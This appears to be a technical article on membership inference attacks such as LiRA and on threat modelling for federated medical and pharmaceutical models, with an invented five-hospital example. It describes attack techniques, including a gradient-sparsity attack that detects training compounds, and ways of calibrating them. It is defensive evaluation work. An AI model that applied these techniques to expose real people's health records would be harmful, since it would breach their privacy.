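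A developer can calculate the loss ratio without running an attack, and across 41 configurations it rose and fell with LiRA's success. But a low ratio doesn't prove that a model is safe. On shopping records, for example, LiRA found 4.5% of the members of baseline models with a loss ratio of only 1.7.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues conclude that these training methods can protect privacy without lowering accuracy. This was true on CIFAR-10, but regularisation alone lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 68.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.9% to 93.2% on shopping records. In their review, Jebreel and colleagues say that losing one percentage point of accuracy to differential privacy could be serious in medicine.

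### Setting the threshold without the target's data

The rates above are for an attacker who sets the threshold using the target's own members and non-members. An auditor who works for the model's owner can do this, but an outsider does not know which records are members, which is what the attack is meant to find out.

In a more realistic test, the attacker worked out which threshold would give the intended FPR on each of the other 255 models, and applied the median of these thresholds to the target. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, the average TPR hardly changed, but the actual FPR for the regularised targets was 0.19%, almost twice the intended rate. The next table gives the average PPV for this attacker at two intended false positive rates:

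| Target | FPR 0.001%, 10% members | FPR 0.001%, 1% members | FPR 0.1%, 10% members | FPR 0.1%, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.5% | 94.7% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Regularised | 90.9% | 66.5% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Regularised, with transfer learning | 70.8% | 49.1% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

At the stricter threshold, LiRA still identified 4.0% of the overfitted baseline's training members, and nearly all the candidates it flagged were members, even when only 1% of the candidates were. A hospital that overfits its model is therefore still exposed under realistic thresholds and when members are rare.

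The stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but is harder to set. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to 0.25 false alarms. The threshold therefore has to lie just above the highest non-member score, which varies a good deal from model to model. For the regularised targets, thresholds typically differed from their median by 27% at an intended FPR of 0.001%, compared with 7.5% at 0.1%.

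When the attacker could use the target's own data, the stricter threshold produced no false alarms, so the PPV was 100% for any share of members. This is weak evidence of the PPV on new candidates. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, zero false alarms among 25,000 non-members would be compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.012%. At that FPR and the regularised targets' TPR of 0.248%, the PPV would be 70% if 10% of candidates were members and 17% if 1% were.

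### When an average hides the false alarms

The average PPV of 90.9% for the regularised targets is easy to misread. For the same targets and threshold, the average TPR was 0.224% and the average FPR was 0.033%. Putting these into the PPV formula with 10% members gives

(0.1 × 0.224) / (0.1 × 0.224 + 0.9 × 0.033) ≈ 43%.

Both numbers are right. The higher one is the average of the PPVs for each target, so every target counts equally. The lower one in effect pools the flags from all the targets, so a target that produces thousands of false alarms counts for far more than one that produces none.

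The standard deviation of the FPR was 0.466 percentage points, 14 times the average, which suggests that very few targets caused most of the false alarms. One target with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 targets with an FPR of about 0.002% would produce roughly these figures. That one target would account for about 1,900 false alarms, and the other 255 together for about 130. The median threshold was probably much too low for that target.

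An attacker with a single target would therefore usually get reliable flags, but occasionally nearly worthless ones. Someone testing thousands of people would notice if the attack flagged 7% of them instead of a fraction of 1%, but someone testing one patient would have no such warning. An evaluator should report both averages and the number of targets for which the flags were unreliable.

The choice of LiRA version also affects the conclusion. The PPVs above are for the version that estimates a separate spread of scores for each record. Another version uses one shared spread for all records, which is less precise but more stable. Against the regularised targets at the stricter threshold, the shared-spread version found 0.64% of members, almost three times as many as the per-record version. Its average PPV was 96.7% when 10% of records were members and 80.1% when 1% were. The 96.7% exceeds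 the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require of a reliable attack in their review. A sensible attacker would pick this version, so by their own standard, regularisation alone did not make LiRA unreliable on CIFAR-10.

### Different risks for different people

Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single record requires training thousands of models, so evaluators usually pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the pooled rate is the average of the individual records' rates. A pooled rate of 0.1% could therefore mean 0.19% for one patient and 0.01% for another. Pooling also overstated the average share of members found, compared with calculating it separately for each record using 4,096 shadow models.

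Their remedy is to rescale each score before pooling,

z = (φ − μ₀) / σ₀,

where φ is the model's converted confidence in the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation for models that did not train on it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one threshold then gives every record the same FPR. With this change, 64 shadow models were enough to get close to the record-by-record result.

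Jälkö and colleagues also found that the usual way of choosing shadow data exaggerates the risk. Random halves of one fixed pool share many records, so models trained on them vary less than models trained on fresh data would. The variance shrinks by a factor of roughly

1 − N/N₊,

where N is the number of training records and N₊ is the size of the pool. With halves, the factor is 0.5, and LiRA's two distributions look about 1.4 times as far apart as they should. A true AUC of 84% would then appear as 92%. This is the most the effect could do, because part of the variation comes from randomness in the training itself, which does not depend on the pool.

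Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also trained on halves of a fixed pool, so their figures may overstate what an outsider could achieve. But an attacker who knows the actual pool faces the smaller variation. For example, if a consortium selected half of a patient register for training and one member had the whole register, correcting for the pool would understate the risk from that member.

Even a well-calibrated TPR is an average over people. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) audited diagnostic models patient by patient, since one patient often contributes several similar records. Attacks succeeded almost perfectly on some patients even when the overall result was close to random guessing. Larger models left more patients highly exposed, and underrepresented groups, defined, for example, by disease, race or insurance, were at greater risk. This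 supports Aerni and colleagues' finding that averages can hide the most exposed records. The researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model, according to a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026).

### Whether another run finds the same people

A hospital might use an attack to find its most exposed patients and remove them from the training data. This works only if the attack finds the same patients after retraining. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated their experiment with the regularised CIFAR-10 models 12 times, changing only the random seed. They counted a photograph as exposed in a run if LiRA correctly flagged it in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it.

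At an intended FPR of 0.001%, any two runs agreed on about half of the photographs that either identified. Only 367 (7.6%) of the 4,833 photographs identified by at least one run were identified by all 12. At an FPR of 0.1%, this overlap was 15.2%.

These figures are low partly because they require agreement among 12 runs. If every exposed photograph had a two-in-three chance of appearing in each run, two runs would overlap by half, as they did here, but fewer than 1% of the photographs would appear in all 12. The observed overlap of 7.6% therefore suggests that some photographs are exposed repeatedly, while many others are exposed only in some runs. Counting only photographs that LiRA flagged in at least five models doubled the overlap to 15.4%.

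LiRA ranked photographs more consistently than it flagged them. Across all 50,000 photographs, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.83. For 368 photographs to appear in every run's selection, each selection had to include the top 2.24% of that run's ranking. Together, these selections contained 2,280 different photographs, fewer than half as many as with the threshold. A photograph that dropped out of the top 1% usually stayed within the top 3%. A hospital that wants to protect its most exposed patients should therefore select a generous share from the top of the ranking, preferably from several runs.

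This instability is weak evidence about the safety of a model already in use. A patient whom LiRA flags in only one of 12 retrained models is still exposed if the hospital releases that one. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues make the same distinction and present their result as a limit on what a single test can show about particular records.

### How certain an attacker has to be

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues recommend assuming that at most 10% of the candidates are members, but the right figure depends on whom the attacker tests. For a stranger who tests everyone in a city, the share of members is very low. A relative who knows that someone attended a particular clinic during the study may already put the chance of membership at 50%. If the attack then flagged that person as a member, the rates in the earlier example would raise the estimate to 96%.

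The PPV also does not show how much the attacker learned from the attack. If 95% of the candidates are members, flagging people at random gives a PPV of 95%, although the attacker has learned nothing. An attack that raises the probability that a person is a member from 1% to 22% leaves the attacker unsure but reveals much more. Evaluators should therefore report PPVs for several plausible shares of members and the ratio of TPR to FPR.

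An attack can still do harm when its guesses are uncertain if the attacker doesn't need proof. If an insurer rejects everyone flagged by an attack with a PPV of 70%, seven in ten of the people rejected had records in the training data and three did not. False alarms make the attack less useful to a careful attacker, but they spread the harm to people who never took part.

The attacker in the 2026 results also has considerable advantages. It can train hundreds of shadow models on data from the same distribution as the target's, and it knows the target's architecture and training settings well enough to imitate them. The researchers removed only the attacker's ability to set the threshold on the target's data and the assumption that half of the candidates are members, and they tested the attack on better-trained targets. An outsider with poorly matched data would probably do worse than these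 figures suggest.

A consortium member might do better than the attacker in these tests, who could only query a finished, centrally trained model. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues warn that access to gradients or to a model's internal values can increase the leak, and that scarce or unbalanced data can bring back the differences in error that LiRA exploits. Small hospitals training on rare diseases may face both problems.

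## How to build a threat model for a particular deployment

A consortium that wants to know whether its own system is safe cannot simply borrow the attacker from a published experiment. It has to describe the attackers that its system could plausibly face and test each of them. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. List the parties and what each one receives, during training and afterwards.
2. Name the plausible attackers and their motives.
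3. Assign each attacker access, auxiliary data, behaviour and a budget, with a written reason for each.
4. Choose attacks that suit the system, and test a ladder of attackers from the strongest to the expected one.
5. Remove the attacker's advantages one at a time, then together.
6. Report how often a flag would be right, using plausible shares of members.
7. Name the events that would reopen the analysis.

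ETH SRI Lab's *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* describes a similar start. Before attacking several competing privacy systems, the team studied the data, the parties, their interactions and the privacy claims of each system.

### An invented example with five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals use FedAvg to predict which patients will return within 30 days of leaving a psychiatric ward. Each hospital trains on 4,000 patients and keeps another 1,000 for testing. The model is a small neural network with 20 inputs, including age, medication, blood-test results and length of stay. In each of 50 rounds, every hospital takes 400 local steps (five passes through its training data in batches of 50) and sends its new parameters to a server at a university. The hospitals keep the finished model and run a website where approved users can enter a patient's details and read the predicted probability of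 readmission.

Learning that someone was in the training data would reveal that they had been in a psychiatric ward. Three attackers are plausible:

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Auxiliary data | Behaviour | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating server | An intruder wants records for blackmail | Each hospital's parameters in every round; the training settings | Public health statistics | Watches, but could alter the model or the settings | Several months and rented computers |
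| Fellow hospital | An employee wants to know whether a local politician was a patient elsewhere | The shared model in every round; the other hospitals' combined update | 5,000 patients with the same variables | Watches, but could add false records | A few weeks on the hospital's computers |
| Insurer with query access | Wants to refuse applicants with a psychiatric history | One probability per query; 1,000 queries a month | Applicants' medical files, without length of stay or readmission | Queries only | One contractor for a month |

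Someone outside the project should be able to check the reason for each entry. For example, the insurer doesn't know the length of stay because it gets applicants' files from their family doctors. An insurer that also pays hospital bills would know the length of stay, but it would already know about the admission.

An attacker's lack of expertise is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) describes a public challenge in which one entrant used the standard version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to build a highly successful attack. A hospital should therefore not assume that a curious employee would need a machine-learning specialist to carry out an attack.

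The entries also affect one another. To query the model about an applicant, the insurer has to guess their length of stay. If it tries 30 possible values for each applicant, its monthly query allowance covers only 33 applicants. A test of the attack has to include this guessing, because each extra guess adds a chance of a false alarm.

### A standard template, and threats without an attacker

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, offer a template with fixed options, which makes threat models easier to compare:

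| Category | Options | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Eight roles, such as data owner, model trainer and client | Client |
| Objective | A particular attack | Membership inference |
| Capability | Honest-but-curious or malicious | Honest-but-curious |
| Optimisation | Adaptive or not | Adaptive |
| Model knowledge | None, black-box, grey-box or white-box; labels only, the top few predictions or all of them | Black-box, all predictions |
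| Interaction | No queries, one, a fixed number or unlimited | 1,000 a month |
| Data knowledge | No access, or data with no, partial or full overlap with the training set | No known overlap |

In this template, a client is someone who uses the model, not an organisation that helps to train it. None of the eight roles is specifically a server that combines updates. For a federated system, the evaluator should add which rounds the attacker sees and whether updates arrive separately or as a sum. The evaluator should also add separate entries for motive and money.

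Some privacy harms can occur without an attacker. NIST's draft guidance on genomic data uses LINDDUN, a method for finding several types of privacy threat in a diagram of how data move through a system. NIST's *Appendix C* explains that such threats are often side effects of other goals, and that a system can pose a threat while working as designed. In the example, the hospitals' website might store everything its users type, which would create a new collection of psychiatric records that no membership test would find.

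### Adapting the attacks to the system

Standard attacks can miss a weakness specific to one system. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, avoided this problem when they assessed the risks of MELLODDY, a consortium of pharmaceutical companies. They listed the confidential assets and possible attackers, then the existing protections, the risks and the attacks that could bring them about, and finally further protections. They recommend repeating these steps until every remaining risk is acceptable.

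They focused on whether a partner or the server could learn that someone had trained on a particular compound, which might reveal a drug in development. They gave this risk the highest of four severity ratings. The companies shared only the first part of the model, the trunk, and kept private the parts that produced predictions, so an attacker had no shared predictions to analyse.

One of their attacks used the trunk's internal outputs instead. The attacker trained a shadow model on similar labelled data and learned how these outputs differed between members and non-members. The attack was 62.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

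A simpler attack did better by exploiting how the companies described their compounds. Each compound was a list of 32,000 numbers, fewer than 70 of which were non-zero on average. For the weight that connects input i to neuron j, the gradient from one compound is

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = xᵢ δⱼ,

where xᵢ is the input and δⱼ measures how the error changes with the neuron's total input. If xᵢ is zero, so is the gradient. The attacker checks every non-zero position in the target compound and flags the compound if, at each one, more than half of the gradients are also non-zero. This requires no shadow models and no data except the compound itself, and it works on the sum of all the partners' gradients.

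The attack was 82.4% accurate on equal numbers of batches with and without the compound. It detected every batch that contained the compound, so it must also have flagged about 35% of those that did not. If only one batch in ten contained the compound, about 24% of the flags would be correct.

The five hospitals could have a similar weakness. Suppose they add a yes-or-no input for a rare diagnosis and code "no" as zero. In plain gradient descent, the weights attached to that input change only if at least one patient has the diagnosis. The server could then learn from a hospital's update that it has such a patient, even after 400 local steps. Testing for this leak takes minutes, whereas a general search for patient records might run for days and miss it.

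### What the pharmaceutical assessment left open

Pejo and colleagues assessed attacks by partners and the server, but not by outsiders. They also left out active attacks, arguing that a partner who corrupts the training damages its own copy of the model. Others can check this argument, but it may not hold for a partner who manipulates only a few updates. Their experiments used public data and a trunk with 40 units, compared with 6,000 in the typical model they describe.

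They also turned accuracy into risk in a questionable way. Treating 82% and 60% as the attacks' chances of success, they calculated the chance that at least one would succeed as

1 − (1 − 0.82)(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.93.

The same formula would give two attackers who guess by tossing coins a 75% chance of success. An evaluator should instead run the combined attack and measure its true and false positive rates.

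Setting small gradient entries to zero reduced the simpler attack to guessing and raised the model's accuracy from 70.8% to 73.4%. But the attack works by looking for non-zero entries, which is the signal the defence removes. An attacker who knew about the defence might use another signal. The evaluator should therefore adapt the attack to each defence before concluding that the defence works.

### When attackers help one another

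A table with one row per attacker can miss what two of them could achieve together. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as coordination in which the results of one attack improve another. They consider attackers who poison the training to help someone attack the finished model, and attackers who share what they learn from a finished model. Their guideline compares what the first attack produces with what the second one needs:

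- If the first attack increases something that helps the second, the attackers may benefit from colluding.
- If it changes the same factor in an unhelpful direction, they probably won't.
- If the attacks have no known factor in common, the guideline gives no answer.

Reconstructed training records could improve the data that a membership attacker uses to train shadow models. Duddu and colleagues tested this with LiRA on CIFAR-10. When reconstructions replaced half of the attacker's data, the true positive rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5% at the same false positive rate. When they replaced three quarters, the rate was only 2.1%, perhaps because errors in the reconstructions accumulated. On CIFAR-100, the true positive rate never rose by more than 0.3 percentage points.

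Copying the target model helped much more with a different attack, in which the attacker tried to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the people in the training photographs. The attack was right 70% of the time with independently trained shadow models, though this varied greatly between runs, and 99% of the time with shadow models copied from the target through queries.

Stronger access can make such help unnecessary. An attacker who already has the parameters does not need a copy of the model, and one who has all the training records does not need reconstructions of them. In the example, the fellow hospital would gain nothing from a copy that the insurer made by querying the website. The hospital could gain a lot from the server, which sees each hospital's parameters separately, and the server could use the fellow hospital's patient records to train shadow models.

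The evaluator should therefore add a row for the server and one hospital acting together. Simply pooling what two parties see is worth testing even if neither has completed an attack. This condition for testing is broader than the guideline's.

### The NIST genomics challenge

NIST's 2025 challenge tested a server and a client acting together. In the part that de Carvalho Bertoli entered, four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The challenge used soybean data in place of human genomes, which would have been too sensitive to publish. Entrants had to work out which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

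The attacker could query each client's model separately and knew the training settings. NIST also supplied two sets of records for each client, one with both members and non-members and one with only non-members. De Carvalho Bertoli calls this realistic because an attacker could buy similar data from brokers. A threat model for a real deployment would need separate evidence that an attacker could get such data.

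The collusion assumption came from the contest's design. NIST gave entrants the membership list for Client 4 as demonstration data for trying out their methods. De Carvalho Bertoli interpreted this as a client that shares its records with the server. His attack trained seven simple classifiers on the models' predictions and used Client 4's list to learn how to combine the classifiers' results with the model's error.

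| Measure | No differential privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly, out of 73 | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Client 4's members found with at most one false alarm | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Same test, simplified LiRA | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Accuracy of the shared model in a separate simulation | About 93% | 80% to 85% | 16% to 47% |

Random assignment would be right about 26% of the time, so the attack did no better than chance at ε = 10. It found none of 13 members, but that result is compatible with a true positive rate of up to about 21%. The models with differential privacy also differed from the others in their optimiser and normalisation, as well as in the added noise.

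The shared model was nearly useless at ε = 10, since random guessing among four colours would be right 25% of the time. The simulation divided the data evenly among the clients, and uneven data might have made the model worse. But the models in the challenge trained for 100 passes on very few records, which probably made members easier to identify than in an ordinary deployment.

NIST judged the protection less favourably. It found that the most successful membership attacks worked about equally well at ε = 10, at ε = 200 and without differential privacy, and that the best attack on the most exposed client had an 80% success rate. During preparations, the organisers added so much noise that the models failed at their task, yet membership attacks still worked. These findings conflict with the steady decline in the table. NIST may have considered other entries or given more weight to the most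 exposed client. Either way, the failure of one entrant's attack at ε = 10 is weak evidence that this setting protects anyone.

An attack's success rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance. In an early summary of the challenge, *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Mitchell (2025) reported that most teams had re-identified 20% to 30% of records, even from models with differential privacy. If chance gives about 26%, most of those results were very little evidence that the attacks worked better than guessing.

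Reconstruction needed an even more careful baseline, because an attacker who simply submitted a public reference genome would get most positions right. NIST therefore scored about 30 highly variable genes that together could identify more than 80% of the individuals. On the soybean data, entrants recovered less than 10% of those genes. Results on a second dataset, from dogs, were also poor until NIST gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and separately to the research organisation MITRE. Both found a better way to represent the data, and accuracy rose to as much as 40%.

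The challenge varied the defence but not the attacker's advantages, so its results cannot show how much the attack depended on Client 4's list, the supplied records or separate access to each client's model. Other researchers can now investigate this, because NIST's *PETs Testbeds* provides the code and the soybean data.

### Testing a ladder of attackers

For the five hospitals, the evaluator could test the server in four versions:

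| Step | Attacker | What it adds to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An auditor who inserts test records, chooses the starting parameters and sees every update | Checks any claimed ε and finds programming errors |
| 2 | The server with one hospital's records and membership list | Shows the damage from the most harmful plausible partnership |
| 3 | The server alone, with matching records that the hospitals lent it for accuracy checks | Isolates the value of the partner's membership list |
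| 4 | The server alone, with public statistics | Estimates the expected risk |

If a strong, well-designed attack fails at step 2, the evaluator has some reason to expect it to fail at steps 3 and 4 as well. If it succeeds at step 2 but fails at step 4, the system's safety depends on attackers lacking the advantages the evaluator removed between those steps. The hospitals then know which assumptions they have to keep true, for example by not sharing any records with the server.

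The fellow hospital and the insurer need separate lists of attacker assumptions, each ordered from strongest to weakest, because they have different kinds of access. The insurer's list might start with an attacker who has the full parameters, matching data and the training settings, and end with one who has 1,000 queries, incomplete medical files and a guess at the settings.

Removing the attacker's advantages one at a time shows what each contributes while the others remain. This can be misleading if one advantage can replace another. For example, if the server has matching records from both a partner hospital and its own test set, removing either source may make no difference, although removing both would stop the attack.

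An attacker's advantages can also reinforce one another. When Golbari and colleagues removed all three kinds of knowledge together, the separate losses roughly multiplied for LiRA, but Attack R found only about half as many members as multiplying its losses would predict. An evaluator therefore cannot assume either pattern.

An evaluator can test all eight combinations of three attacker advantages, but ten advantages give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for most projects. With that many, the evaluator should test removing each advantage alone, removing all of them together, and removing any group that a single event could change. For example, a partnership between the server and a hospital would supply both matching data and a membership list.

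### Turning test results into a risk

Suppose the insurer's attack has a true positive rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If these rates hold for each group of applicants, the share of flags that are right (the PPV) depends on whom the insurer tests:

| People tested | Assumed share of members | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1% | 17% |
| Applicants who take psychiatric medication | 10% | 69% |
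| An applicant whom the insurer already suspects | 50% | 95% |

The choice of non-members matters as much as the formula. The patients the hospitals held out for testing have all been in a psychiatric ward, so flagging one of them would still expose a true and sensitive fact. Most applicants have never been in such a ward, so to estimate the insurer's false positive rate, the evaluator needs records from ordinary patients, with the length of stay filled in as the insurer would guess it.

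Even 5,000 such records give an imprecise estimate of the false-positive rate. Five false alarms would give a rate of 0.1%, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.03% and 0.23%. The PPV for all applicants could then be between 8% and 38%. The hospitals should publish this range, and separate results for each hospital and for the most exposed patients.

If the hospitals use differential privacy, they also need to know what the stated ε covers. NIST intends *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge privacy claims, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified.

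In the example, a guarantee might cover one hospital stay instead of one patient. If each stay has an ε of 2 and a patient has four stays in the data, the limit for that patient is an ε of 8. Psychiatric patients who return often, whom the model is meant to help, would have the weakest guarantee.

### Adding secure aggregation or publishing the model

A change to the system can alter one row of the threat model and leave the others as they were:

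| Attacker | Tests in the original system | With secure aggregation | With a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating server | Membership tests on each hospital's parameters; record reconstruction; altered models and settings | Membership tests on the combined model; attempts to isolate one hospital | No new access |
| Fellow hospital | Membership tests on all 50 shared models, with its own patients as shadow data; false records | The same tests | No new access |
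| Insurer | Query attacks with incomplete records and a limited number of queries | The same tests | Attacks with all parameters and unlimited queries |

Secure aggregation changes only the server's row, because neither the fellow hospital nor the insurer ever saw individual updates. The evaluator still has to test whether the server can isolate one hospital, both alone and with another hospital's help.

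The server also controls the training settings. In the original system, it could tell one hospital to take a single step over one batch, which would turn an update based on 400 steps into a gradient from 50 patients. A hospital can refuse such a change if it checks the settings before each round. The tests should include a server that attempts this change.

Publishing the model mainly changes the third row. The attacker could then be anyone who downloads the file, including another psychiatric hospital with thousands of similar patients, rather than only an insurer with an account, and could query the model without limit. Since nobody can recall a published model, the hospitals should repeat the tests before release, assuming an attacker who has the full parameters and matching data.

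If the hospitals make both changes, the fellow hospital may become the greatest remaining insider threat. It has successive versions of the model, which the public lacks, and probably the best-matching data.

### Events that reopen the analysis

Each written reason suggests an event that would undermine it:

| Assumption | Reason | Event that reopens the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The server has no matching records | The hospitals lend it none | It receives a test set, or a hospital starts working with the operator |
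| No one can isolate a hospital's contribution | All five take part in every round | A hospital joins, leaves or misses a round |
| The insurer lacks the length of stay | Its files come from family doctors | Someone leaks or sells hospital discharge records |
| The insurer sees only a limited number of probabilities | The website enforces the limit | The hospitals raise the limit or publish the model |
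| The known attacks find few patients | The evaluator ran the best available ones | Researchers publish a stronger attack, or the hospitals retrain the model |

A change in membership is easy to overlook because it looks administrative. Pejo and colleagues simulated a company leaving a consortium that used secure aggregation. Their attack detected a compound in 26 of 30 passes through the data before the company left and in none of the 30 afterwards. The probability of this happening by chance is about 4 in 10 trillion, so the attacker could conclude that the compound belonged to that company.

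This example shows that secure aggregation can hide each partner's contribution in every round and still fail to hide it over time. The example may be unusually clear, since the same attack wrongly flagged about a third of batches on average. The five hospitals could keep membership fixed during training, or repeat the tests before anyone joins or leaves. A merger needs the same attention, because the new organisation would know two of the five contributions and could subtract both.
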